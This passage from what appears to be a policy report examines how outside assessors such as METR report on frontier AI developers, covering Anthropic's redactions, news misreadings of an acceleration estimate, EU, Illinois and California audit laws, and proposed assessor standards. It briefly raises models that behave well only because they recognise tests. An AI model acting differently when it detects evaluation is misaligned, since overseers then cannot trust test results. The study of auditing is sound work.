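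METR conceded that the report did not achieve "evidence transparency", the fuller disclosure that Cotra had called for in September. She cited METR's investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as a report that came close. She wrote that careful readers of that report could interpret the findings about as well as she could. Nobody outside METR and Anthropic can interpret the findings of the acceleration assessment that well.

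The redactions could also mislead readers about how strong METR's case is. Mowshowitz thinks METR was implying that it had a stronger case than it was allowed to publish. This is plausible, since METR found the redacted evidence more informative. But that evidence could still leave a great deal of doubt, and readers can't tell how much it would have persuaded them.

### Anthropic's reasons for the redactions

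Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduced. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision but said it was still weighing the pros and cons.

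Anthropic had described outside evaluators as a partial solution to this problem three weeks earlier. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it gives evaluators deep access and has them share "evidence and reasoned conclusions". The acceleration report gave the public the conclusions but much less of the evidence, though McCandlish noted that work on the report had begun well before the new arrangements and was separate from them.

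METR recorded Anthropic's explanation without endorsing it. It also acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies, so readers shouldn't treat a lack of criticism as agreement.

Brinsa objected that METR controlled its methods and conclusions while Anthropic controlled the evidence. He pointed to a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Readers could not have known how close the estimate was to two until an outsider compared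 the versions, although the public wording was not false.

Mowshowitz was more forgiving of the redactions. He would have preferred fewer, but accepted them if there would have been no report without them. He also suggested that Congress ask to see the full report, and he supported the writer Kelsey Piper's proposal to subpoena Anthropic.

The roadmap argument is strongest against full publication. One of Cotra's reasons for transparency is that companies learn from each other's public reports, which Anthropic wants to prevent here. That reason applies better to methods of managing risk than to methods of speeding up research. But her concern about overly friendly evaluators applies just as much to a report on acceleration.

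It is also hard for outsiders to separate Anthropic's two reasons, because information that helps a competitor go faster is usually commercially valuable too. Reuters described the same difficulty in October, citing a person familiar with earlier dealings who said that information companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. But neither reason would prevent Anthropic from showing the 100-page version to a government body that builds no models and can keep secrets.

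### The attribution judgement as a critical matter

METR could have put what it disclosed about AI's share in one passage. The illustration below uses the four-part form of a critical audit matter in a US audit report. The wording is invented, but the facts come from accounts of METR's assessment.

> We estimated how much of Anthropic's acceleration on well-specified tasks in October 2026 was due to its use of AI. This was especially hard to judge because nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI. Other factors probably contributed, particularly in late 2025, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share. We ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, interviewed about 15 staff and gave little weight to their informal polls. Our best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. This work reduced our uncertainty about that share,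 but it remains substantial. Anthropic redacted some of the evidence we used to weigh the explanations, which is covered in the table of redacted evidence. The estimate affects our conclusions about the causes of acceleration and the risk of further acceleration. This passage does not qualify our estimate of the overall pace, and it is not a finding about whether Anthropic is safe.

The last sentence guards against false reassurance, which the wording prescribed for American auditors doesn't address. The third part includes an outcome, which those auditors may omit.

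An assessor could not copy unchanged the auditors' statement that a critical matter does not alter the opinion in any way. METR's estimate of the overall pace doesn't depend on how much of the acceleration AI caused, because Anthropic's models would be improving just as fast whatever the cause. But METR also warned that better models could speed up progress even more, and that warning is stronger if AI is already causing most of the acceleration. If hiring had caused it, further acceleration would depend less on better models and more on Anthropic's ability to keep recruiting. The limiting sentence therefore mentions only the overall pace, and the fourth part directs readers to the conclusion that depends on the judgement.

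The illustration omits how close the judgement was, which only METR could supply. A sentence on what evidence would have reduced the estimate from 80% to 50% would help readers more than another description of the interviews.

### How the ranges fared in the news

The Associated Press story, as NDTV carried it, begins with the claim that Anthropic is developing its AI systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". It limits the claim to well-specified tasks only several paragraphs later, and again gives the doubling without a range. The story mentions the redactions and the disagreement within METR's team, so readers can tell that the estimate is uncertain, but not by how much.

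The story also linked the finding to a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for the industry to slow down. The summary at the top of KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* turned this link into a claim by METR that Anthropic was accelerating development "despite" his call. Amodei published his essay on 12 September, and METR's benchmark estimate covers growth since October 2025, so most of the period came before the essay. A reader of the summary could easily think METR had accused the company of hypocrisy, when it had measured the pace of development.

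The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* said that the pace of progress had doubled, then quoted the 95% interval. It also presented the Slack polls as a key takeaway about productivity and called them informal, but a figure of 12 is much more memorable than the word "informal". Infobae reported the same polls with METR's explanation of why they were very weak evidence. It also gave both ranges, mentioned the redactions, and explained why the estimate might be too high or too low. Its headline said only that the models were advancing at double speed.

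Mowshowitz included the range of 1.3 to 3 but labelled it "CI", for confidence interval. This made METR's subjective judgement look like a statistical result, although he later quoted METR's original wording. The German translation on uncutnews.ch shows that readers can be misled even when they have all of METR's caveats. In a preface, its editor, Patrick Wood, pointed out that METR had used the word "acceleration" 153 times, which is not evidence of how fast AI is improving, and he shortened his own estimate of how long AI capabilities take to double.

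### Anthropic's position on its own threshold

McCandlish had promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stood in relation to its safety policy. In a companion review, METR had called it plausible that models from mid-July had crossed the policy's early warning threshold for acceleration. Cotra went further and wrote that, from her reading of the report and the policy, Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already.

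Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows this because the threshold covers both observed and expected speed-ups.

Anthropic could therefore accept that the threshold applied without settling how much of the current acceleration was due to AI. The filing is compatible with METR's estimate and with a considerably lower one, but someone who reads only that Anthropic met the threshold five days after METR's report may think the company confirmed METR's estimate.

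### Nuance and predictable misreading

In its earlier notes on scientific communication, METR (2025) described two extreme ways to deal with such misreadings. An assessor can emphasise the lesson it thinks readers should learn, which misleads them if the assessor is wrong. Or it can report exactly what it observed and leave the interpretation to readers, which produces predictable misunderstandings among people who are in a hurry or lack context.

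The notes discuss a trial in which experienced software developers worked more slowly with AI tools than without them. METR considered focusing the title of its main graph on the developers' overestimates of how much AI had helped, because the evidence for that was stronger and more likely to apply elsewhere. But it decided this would underplay the slowdown it had measured, so it put the slowdown in the title. It added as much context as would fit because it expected people to share the graph without the paper.

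METR had learned this partly from its research on time horizons, which measures the length of tasks that AI can complete. Many readers applied the results to all tasks, but METR had meant them to apply only to software tasks that a program can score. The paper discussed this limit at length, but METR wished its blog post had been clearer. In January 2026, one of the main authors wrote in a note from METR (2026) that many people still overstated the precision of the measurements.

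In the acceleration report, METR could not just publish its observations and let readers interpret them, because Anthropic had removed too many. METR had to emphasise its own conclusions, so their wording was especially important. When the Associated Press reported METR's main estimate, it kept the phrase "well-specified tasks", which METR had included in the same sentence as the estimate, but left out the range of 1.3 to 3, which METR had put in the next sentence.

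METR also wrote that Anthropic appeared to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the previous two. That sentence was easy to quote without a range, and NDTV quoted it. Using its 95% interval, METR could have written that in one year Anthropic had made between one and a half and nearly three years' worth of progress at its earlier rate. That wording is clumsier and still leaves out the alternative analyses that gave results as low as 1.1, but a journalist who quoted it would have had to include the uncertainty.

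## Laws on what an audit report must conclude

METR chose which conclusions to publish about Anthropic and how to word them. Auditors have less freedom under three recent sets of laws. The European Union (EU) prescribes how auditors of the largest online platforms combine dozens of small conclusions into one verdict. From 2028, Illinois will require auditors of the largest AI developers to report whether each developer "substantially complied" with the central section of its AI safety law. California will require AI auditors to disclose gaps in their evidence, though it doesn't require AI developers to hire an auditor.

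| | European Union | Illinois | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have an audit | Very large online platforms and search engines, every year | Large developers of advanced AI, every year from 2028 | Nobody, under these two laws |
| Overall verdict | Required, in one of three grades | The auditor describes whether the developer substantially complied | Not required |
| How the parts add up | One negative conclusion makes the whole negative | The auditor decides | No rule |
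| Hard judgements | No separate passage, but an analysis of the risk of error for each obligation | No express duty | No express duty |
| Gaps in evidence | The auditor explains why they could not conclude | No express duty | The auditor describes material gaps and anything in scope they did not assess |
| What the public gets | The report without confidential information | The developer's summary and a redacted report | Nothing required |
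| Government access to the full report | Yes | No express right | No general right, though the state may seek information when it investigates an auditor |

### How the EU adds up the parts

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) deals with illegal content and other risks of online services. It covers recommender systems, the algorithms that decide what each user sees, though it isn't specifically about AI. Article 37 requires platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large to hire an independent auditor at least once a year. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets detailed rules for these audits and also mentions chat functions built on large language models.

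The auditor reaches a separate conclusion on each obligation, such as the duty to explain how a recommender system works. The conclusion is positive if the platform complied and negative if it didn't. It is "positive with comments" if the platform complied but the auditor recommends minor improvements, or has remarks on the benchmarks the platform uses to check its own compliance. The auditor must reach every conclusion with reasonable assurance, and can't do less work and offer limited assurance.

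These conclusions then determine the overall opinion on the platform's legal obligations. The opinion is positive if every conclusion is positive, negative if any is negative, and positive with comments if some have comments and none is negative. Auditors give separate opinions on any voluntary codes of conduct the platform has joined.

Unlike the rules for financial auditors, the EU's formula has no qualified opinion for a problem confined to one part of what was audited, so a platform that breaks one obligation gets the same overall grade as one that breaks them all.

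Suppose 65 obligations apply to a platform, and it has a 99% chance of satisfying the auditor on each, independently of the others. Its chance of satisfying the auditor on all of them is 0.99⁶⁵, or about 52%, so even a platform this diligent would get a negative opinion almost every second year. If its chance on each obligation were 95%, it would avoid a negative opinion less than 4% of the time. The auditor sets a materiality threshold for each obligation, so a trivial lapse need not produce a negative conclusion, but there is no such threshold for the platform as a whole.

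The formula resembles the example of the three routes to harm, where one bad result was enough to show that the total risk was high. That reasoning works when any one route can end in catastrophe, but it works less well for a list that includes both reducing serious risks to society and publishing a report on time as duties.

A missing conclusion is harder to fit into the formula. An auditor who can't reach a conclusion with reasonable assurance must explain why, but the regulation has no grade for this. If an auditor reaches positive conclusions on 64 obligations and no conclusion on the last, the overall opinion meets none of the three definitions. But if the auditor adds a comment to one of the 64, the opinion meets the definition of "positive with comments", which requires only one such conclusion and no negative ones. Read literally, the rules would let a minor criticism make the overall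 opinion favourable while a conclusion is still missing. The auditor can avoid this absurd result by declining to give an overall opinion and explaining why, which the regulation also permits.

### Where the hard judgements go

EU auditors must analyse, for each obligation, the risk that they will reach the wrong conclusion, but they don't have to single out critical matters. The risk can arise because the platform is especially likely to break that obligation, its internal checks miss the breach, or the auditors overlook false or missing information. Auditors do this analysis before starting work and update it if new evidence changes the risk. The report must also describe the planned methods and any later changes to them, and justify the size of any sample.

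Readers can therefore learn where the auditor expected difficulty. A critical audit matter is more informative in one respect, because the auditor writes it after learning what was actually difficult. Neither rule requires the auditor to explain how close the decision was.

The platform's own benchmarks can hide a particularly hard judgement. Suppose a platform must handle users' complaints in a timely way, and it defines "timely" as within 30 days. It meets this target for nearly every complaint, but the auditor thinks 30 days is too slow. The European Commission tells auditors to base their criteria on the platform's benchmarks, and to conclude "positive with comments" if they find the platform compliant by those benchmarks but have remarks on them. The most important question, whether the benchmark is good enough, may then appear only as a comment on a favourable conclusion. Publishing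 the benchmarks at least lets outsiders object to lenient ones, and the DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025), from a research project at the University of Amsterdam, counts them among the reports' useful disclosures.

An EU auditor has to judge whether a platform assessed each of its risks appropriately. In its May 2026 review, METR criticized Anthropic's evidence but agreed that the risk was very low. Under a similar rule for AI developers, that criticism would probably have led to a negative conclusion, and so to a negative overall opinion. Someone who saw only the overall opinion could easily think that METR had found a high risk.

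### Google Play's audit report

Google (2025) published a "non-confidential version" of the audit report on its app store, Google Play, for the year to 31 May 2025. The report first sets aside provisions that don't apply. Article 33, for example, is about how the Commission designates very large platforms, so Google can neither obey nor break it. The legend to the list of remaining provisions has four categories:

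| Category in the report | Grade under the EU rules |
|---|---|
| In compliance | Positive, or positive with comments |
| Partial compliance, since remedied | Negative, "except for" |
| Partial compliance | Negative, "except for" |
| Not in compliance | Negative |

The report takes the phrase "except for" from financial auditors' qualified opinions but uses it with a negative grade. A provision can keep a negative grade even if Google fixed the problem during the audit period. This is consistent with the regulation, which requires auditors to document a breach that lasted only part of the period. A negative grade therefore doesn't show whether the problem still exists.

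Google Play's overall opinion was negative. Under the formula, one conclusion of partial compliance would have been enough to make it negative, even if Google had already dealt with the problem. KPMG counted 19 negative opinions among the 23 services with published reports that year. The four exceptions were Stripchat, Snapchat, Facebook and Instagram.

The previous year's report on YouTube (Google, 2024) has a similar list of 65 provisions. Its legend has only two categories, compliance and partial compliance, so the list contains no provision that YouTube failed outright. According to the magazine Compact, Wikipedia's was the only report that year without a negative conclusion, so YouTube must still have received a negative opinion. The heading describes the list as "management's determinations of compliance", but readers could easily miss this in a document called an audit report and take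 Google's classification of its own compliance for the auditor's findings.

### Two years of negative opinions

In the first round, published in late 2024, 18 of 19 services received negative reports. KPMG noted that these included both adverse and qualified opinions, which financial auditors would have kept separate. Readers learn very little about a platform from a grade that nearly every platform receives. Wikipedia, for example, was the only service to avoid a negative opinion in the first round, but it must have received one in the second, since it isn't among the four exceptions. The change could reflect a serious decline at Wikipedia or a single new lapse.

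The conclusions on individual obligations are more informative, provided that auditors interpret the obligations in the same way, which they don't always do. For example, platforms must let users declare that a post is advertising and show that declaration to other users. The DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compares eight platforms that all passed on this obligation, although their auditors had understood it differently. The grades alone therefore don't show how each auditor interpreted the law.

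*Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) found significant problems in how the auditors of the first 19 services checked the figures that platforms publish about their own practices. Auditors' methods and technical depth also varied widely when they examined AI systems. A more favourable assessment in Tech Policy Press called the first round of platforms' risk assessments and audits the most comprehensive and independent analysis of these services so far. Both views can be right, because very little had been public before.

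Some auditors avoided a verdict on the most contested subjects. The DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) describes four disclaimers for providers that the Commission was investigating. An open investigation may make an auditor cautious, but it doesn't remove the evidence or make a conclusion impossible. FTI Consulting, which audited the social network X, reached unfavourable findings on obligations that the Commission was investigating, though other auditors might have had worse access.

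X then replaced FTI with another firm, BDO. The DSA Observatory saw this as a way to avoid acting on FTI's recommendations. The regulation forbids platforms from interfering with their auditors' methods or conclusions, which gives auditors more protection than METR had when Anthropic could veto its reviews. But the platform still chooses its auditor and can switch the next year, so an auditor who wants to keep the client has a reason to settle close calls in the platform's favour.

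The report that X (2025) published for the following period does have an appendix that AI assessors could use as a model. It lists the procedures the auditor performed, with the nature, timing and results of each test. A sceptical reader can use it to check how much work was behind a positive conclusion. The regulation also requires auditors to attach their contract with the platform, so that readers can look for terms that might have restricted the work.

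Before publishing an audit report, platforms may remove confidential information and material that would endanger security or harm users, under Article 42 of the DSA. They must then send the complete report, with their reasons for the removals, to the Commission and the national regulator, which can check the redactions even though the public cannot.

### Illinois asks whether the developer substantially complied

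On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require third-party audits of AI models, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers to hire an auditor every year if they have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and their revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first meets these conditions, whichever is later.

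The audit concerns the law's section on safety frameworks. That section requires a developer to publish and follow a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. It also requires reports on new models and forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

The auditor's report must include:

- whether the developer has substantially complied with the section;
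- any material deviations, with the reasons for them and recommendations;
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls;
- the people who did the audit, any conflicts of interest, and how the auditor manages such conflicts;
- the methods, and the nature of the information the auditor reviewed;
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

The Illinois law doesn't define "substantially". Suppose a developer's framework promises to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons before staff use it extensively. The developer tests four models but forgets the fifth. An EU auditor who considered the omission material would have to give a negative opinion. An Illinois auditor could report a material deviation and still find that the developer substantially complied, or could decide that the missing test was too important to allow that finding. Two competent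 auditors might disagree, and neither would have to say that the decision had been close.

This flexibility lets auditors distinguish a small failure from a large one, which the EU's formula doesn't allow. But it also makes the overall verdict itself a hard judgement, and the law doesn't require auditors to explain how they reached it beyond describing their methods. A developer could quote "substantially complied" in a press release, and only readers who open the report would learn about the missing test.

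Even an accurate quotation of the audit's verdict could mislead, because many readers would take a verdict on compliance to be about safety. The law lists subjects that a framework has to address, such as the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, but it doesn't set those thresholds. A developer could adopt a weak framework, follow it perfectly and pass the audit.

The ban on misleading statements may bring the audit closer to assessing the risks themselves. If a developer has announced that its model poses a very low risk, an auditor checking compliance with the whole section has to consider whether that claim is materially misleading. This could require much the same work as METR's reviews. But the ban exempts statements made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so the auditor could accept the announcement without agreeing that the risk is very low.

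The law has no express rule for an auditor who can't get enough evidence. It entitles auditors to everything they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. It also requires them to work consistently with "generally accepted auditing standards", which might bring in accountants' rules on qualified opinions and disclaimers, but nobody has yet settled what those standards are for AI. The developer may also restrict auditors' note-taking or forbid them to copy documents, which could make a difficult judgement hard to defend later.

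### Who sees the full Illinois report

The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a high-level summary of the findings and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency. It can redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws.

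The developer is responsible for the summary, and the law doesn't require the auditor to write or approve it. HireVue was in a similar position when it announced ORCAA's findings. Illinois offers some protection by penalizing a developer up to $1 million for a materially misleading statement about its compliance with its framework, and up to $3 million for later violations. The penalty might deter a false summary, but a selective one would be harder to punish, especially if it linked to the full report.

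For each redaction, the developer has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the information itself. It doesn't have to say whether the missing passage mattered to the auditor's verdict, and nothing requires the auditor to comment. Such comments can be useful, as when METR corrected Anthropic's label for a redaction in March 2026.

The developer must keep the complete report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. But the law gives officials access on request only to the version "with redactions", and DLA Piper found no provision that expressly entitles any state body to see what was redacted. The Illinois General Assembly anticipated that officials might obtain complete reports, because it exempted any in their possession from public records requests. Officials might get one voluntarily from a developer, or through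 a lawsuit. Unless they do, they have to judge the redactions from the developer's description, as the public does.

### California regulates the auditor

California's governor signed two bills on AI auditing on 9 September 2026. SB 813, whose final text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), creates an official status for expert auditors, called independent verification organisations (IVOs). By 2028, a state agency must set out how auditors can gain or lose this status. The law explicitly doesn't require any AI developer to hire an IVO, and the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary.

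The version before legislators in July would have required IVOs to be capable of verifying that a system "has achieved and will maintain" an appropriate level of risk, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). That would have been close to an overall verdict on safety. The final law requires expertise in assessing a system's risks and choosing suitable methods, but does not require a judgement that the risk is acceptable. It also drops a planned standards commission, although GovBuddy still describes that commission in a summary marked as verified a week after the signing.

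SB 813 contains almost nothing about what an audit report must include. IVOs must report annually to the state on their own methods and changes to their funding, and may redact trade secrets and sensitive security information. The agency must consider "material misrepresentations" in audit reports when deciding whether to suspend or remove an IVO. In a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system, a court may treat an audit that followed a recognised standard as relevant but not conclusive. Developers therefore have a reason to seek favourable audits, and jurors may have to work out what those audits covered.

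The companion law, AB 1405, has more detailed rules on reports. Its final text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires the state to set up a register of AI auditors by 2029. After that, only registered auditors may examine the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. Their reports must include the scope, the results and the documents needed to show the basis for those results. Auditors must also describe whether the company followed its internal safety standards, as far as these fall within the scope.

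AB 1405 is the only one of these laws with a broad duty to disclose limitations. The auditor has to describe anything within the scope that they did not assess, and any material gaps in the evidence, information, systems or access available to them. If a developer refused to let an auditor search its training data, the auditor would have to disclose the refusal in the report. The EU's rule applies only when the auditor can't reach a conclusion, whereas California's applies even when they can.

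The duty has two large weaknesses. It covers only omissions within the agreed scope, so a developer can still keep an awkward subject out of the report by leaving it out of the contract. The auditor also gives the report to the company, which doesn't have to publish it, so the public may never see the disclosure the law requires.

Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's reporting standards instead, as long as the report covers the same subjects. They may therefore add a formal opinion, while other auditors could list results and limitations without an overall verdict. Readers would need to know which kind of auditor wrote a report to understand why it has no verdict.

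Legislators also removed a clause from AB 1405 that would have forbidden an auditor to "knowingly make a material misrepresentation" in an audit report. The final law instead requires auditors to report their findings objectively and impartially, and lets the state deregister those who break its rules. This duty is broader than the ban in one way, since an auditor could breach it without knowingly misrepresenting anything. Neither Californian law restricts how the audited company may quote a report.

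The legislators foresaw that people might misread the register, so the state's website must prominently state that registration isn't an endorsement of the auditor. But auditors must also put their registration numbers in their advertisements, where the law doesn't require that statement. A customer who sees an official number in an advertisement may well assume that the state has approved the auditor's work. ORCAA's disclaimer failed for much the same reason.

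Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that California's framework was a first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected. If California later makes audits compulsory, the duty to disclose gaps will already apply to them.

### Proposals for national rules

OpenAI called the Californian laws a step in the right direction but would prefer Congress to require independent technical assessments. In July 2026, two federal legislators, one from each party, had a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Under the draft, the federal government would license and oversee IVOs, and large developers would have to hire them for audits.

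Anthropic's proposal from June 2026, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, deals more directly with what the public would learn. An independent evaluator would publish a review of a developer's latest risk report, covering whether its information was adequate, whether its analysis was rigorous, and whether any redactions were appropriate and material. The evaluator would also have to state any disagreement with the developer's key claims, especially its overall rating of each category of risk. METR had been asking almost the same questions about Anthropic's own reports.

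The proposal would give readers separate judgements on the argument, the redactions and the level of risk, whereas the EU's formula would reduce them to one grade. Evaluators could publish concerns about the risk report or the developer's behaviour during the review, as long as they protected confidential information. They could therefore reveal, as METR did in 2025, that a developer had changed an answer under questioning. They would not be asked to identify their hardest judgements.

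Illinois will also let developers comply with a federal law instead of its own if the state designates that law as substantially equivalent. To qualify, the federal law would have to require independent audits of how developers assess catastrophic risks and report safety incidents. Auditors would then examine the risk assessments directly, and a developer could no longer pass merely by following its own weak framework.

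## Proposed standards and access agreements for AI assessors

Illinois will not require audits of AI developers until 2028, and California lets developers decide whether to be audited. For now, what an assessor of an American developer can publish depends mostly on its contract with the developer and on any voluntary standard it follows. Some of the newest contracts let assessors publish their hardest judgements without permission. The standards allow assessors to report such judgements but don't specifically mention them, so an assessor could follow every rule without reporting them.

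### What an audit report should contain

Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to have a scope statement, an assurance level, overall conclusions with the reasoning behind each, recommendations for fixing any problems, and as much documentation of the analysis as confidentiality allows. Unlike the Californian laws, their proposal includes an overall conclusion. In their example, the auditor agrees with a company that its models currently pose a low risk.

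The auditor should also state any reservations about the conclusions, and a judgement that left the auditor in doubt would naturally go there. METR's complaint in May 2026 about Anthropic's evidence would count as a reservation, even though METR agreed with the company's claim. But if an auditor spends a month deciding whether a model behaved well only because it recognised the tests, and concludes that the good behaviour was genuine, the auditor no longer has a reservation to state. The month's work then belongs under reasoning, mixed in with the reasoning for much easier conclusions.

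Brundage and colleagues want an auditor's reasoning to be complete enough that another auditor with the unredacted report and the same access could repeat the key steps and reach similar conclusions. This is a sensible test of most audit work, but competent auditors might not agree on the hardest judgements. The proposal includes a way to find these judgements by having outside watchdogs measure whether auditors who see the same evidence reach similar conclusions.

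An average agreement rate could hide disagreement on a single claim. Suppose five auditors judge the same ten claims, agree on nine of them and split three to two on the tenth. Of the ten pairs of auditors, only four agree about the tenth claim, but the average agreement over all ten claims is still 94%. That looks excellent, although the auditors are almost evenly divided on what may be the most important claim. Readers would need to see the agreement for each claim.

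A single assurance level can mislead in a similar way. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a starting point for all advanced AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Readers of reports at these levels need to know that the auditor still relied partly on what the company said, and that only a fourth-level audit could rule out significant deception. The evidence for the hardest judgement may also be thinner than the evidence for the others, in which case a single level for the whole report overstates the confidence behind that judgement.

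The proposal's expiry conditions may be its most useful idea for hard judgements. Each finding would list the assumptions it depends on, such as the model version and its safety settings, and would lapse when one of them stopped being true. An auditor could also use these conditions to show how close a decision was, for example by writing that the conclusion lapses if the model recognises more than a third of the tests.

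### Would a hard judgement survive the summary?

The public would get only the standard summary, which leaves out the reasoning and so would normally omit the month of argument about test recognition. The summary is more likely to include a reservation, because reservations belong with the conclusions.

The company could also publish its own summary, with the auditor attesting that it is fair. This would have helped with HireVue, because ORCAA would have had to decide whether it was fair to call the early-career assessments "representative". It would probably do less to get hard judgements reported, because an auditor can honestly call a summary fair if it reports the conclusion accurately. For decades, financial auditors published clean opinions without mentioning the estimates they had struggled with.

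Customers could also misread the attestation. A customer who sees the auditor's name under the company's text may think the auditor has vouched for the product, when the auditor has vouched only for the summary.

Readers might not learn the scope in much detail either. Brundage and colleagues write in a footnote that details such as an audit's scope would often be unsuitable for publication, although readers need to know who did the work, when, why and how. The standard summary would still describe the scope in general terms, but readers couldn't tell from a phrase like "risks from misuse" whether the auditor tested every model the company runs or only one.

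The proposal is stronger on the company's influence on the report. Companies could correct factual errors and respond to preliminary conclusions. The auditor would record their objections and include them in the final audit record where appropriate. By contrast, readers of METR's 2025 review can see that the number of issues fell between the draft and the published version, but not what most of them were.

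### AEF-1, a standard written by assessors

The AI Evaluator Forum, whose members assess AI systems, has written what Brundage and colleagues call the first set of standards for evaluating advanced AI. METR's Beth Barnes is among the authors. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) lists the standard, known as AEF-1, in its references under its full title, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. As the title suggests, the standard deals largely with the conditions an assessor needs to do credible work.

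*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises those conditions. The assessor must at least be able to ask the model open-ended questions, and ideally can examine its internal workings. It needs enough time, enough computing power to explore unexpected results, and control over the scope, methods and presentation of results. Brundage and colleagues add that an assessment meeting the standard covers the evaluator's identity, the scope, limits on access and any constraints on publication.

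SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, has explained how it applies the standard. It discloses which configurations of a model it could test. If its access was insufficient, it tells readers so and describes the likely effect on its judgement of the risk. It controls the analysis and writing of its public reports. Developers see a report before publication and can identify confidential business information, but they may not remove a result because it is unfavourable. If SecureBio redacts anything, it states whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions.

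An assessor with these rights could publish its hardest judgement, and readers would learn a good deal about the assessment's scope. But the duty that comes closest to covering hard judgements applies only when access was poor, and evidence can be plentiful but still ambiguous. When CAISI first decided that attackers could do nothing with two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, the difficulty was working out what the flaws made possible. An assessor could meet all the conditions above without reporting that kind of difficulty.

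In biology, explaining a hard judgement may be dangerous. SecureBio withholds information that could help someone cause harm. If its hardest judgement were whether a model's advice would help someone make a pathogen, a full account of its reasons might be more useful to that person than the model's advice. SecureBio could still tell readers that the question had been hard and what kind of evidence settled it.

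Two of SecureBio's practices go beyond AEF-1. Where publication is appropriate, it releases its own report or statement alongside the company's so that nobody takes its findings out of context. It also publishes corrections when it changes its opinion, which is useful for close judgement calls.

Adan and colleagues criticise AEF-1 for assuming that assessors already have enough access to be worth judging. In their study of twelve African evaluation projects, assessors who designed the tests but did not control the computing power, funding and model access needed to run them never had more than partial independence. The sample is small, and METR is in a much stronger position than most small research groups, but METR also depends on access that developers could withdraw.

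### Templates and government guidance

*Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a reporting template in which assessors give justifications, limitations and assumptions throughout. They must explain how they interpreted the scores and why the abilities they tested are relevant to the evaluation's purpose, and state when the results will become obsolete. A completed card would include many judgements that a short report leaves out. But every choice might still get a similar paragraph of justification, so readers couldn't tell which one the assessors had nearly decided differently.

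Government guidance is less demanding so far. In Canada, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* advises evaluators to state which opportunities or risks they are testing for, so that readers can decide whether the design, measurements and data suit that aim. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the European Union and Kenya, covers automated evaluations in its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). These evaluations are the least likely to need a long argument about what a result means, though somebody still has to choose the tests. Notes published by UK AISI leave open how flexible a report template should be and how much evaluators should share, because openness about methods can help people reproduce dangerous capabilities.

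### The EU Code puts the duty on developers

Developers of general-purpose AI can sign the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Its safety and security chapter commits signatories to having "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models (quoted in Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). The developer then documents these evaluations in its own report on the model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

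The developer is therefore responsible for what readers of the model report learn about an outside assessment. Readers will learn of an assessor's hardest judgement only if the assessor wrote it down and the developer passed it on. Illinois has given developers similar control over the public summary of an audit, but it also requires them to publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

An encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists two exemptions from the duty to use external evaluators. A developer is exempt if it can't find a qualified evaluator, or if it can demonstrate that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, partly by comparing their benchmark results. Deciding whether two models are similarly safe may be the hardest judgement in the process, and under this exemption the developer makes the case without an external evaluator having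 tested the new model.

### Who can publish under Anthropic's terms

In October 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. On 15 October, Anthropic described three tiers of evaluator, each with different rights.

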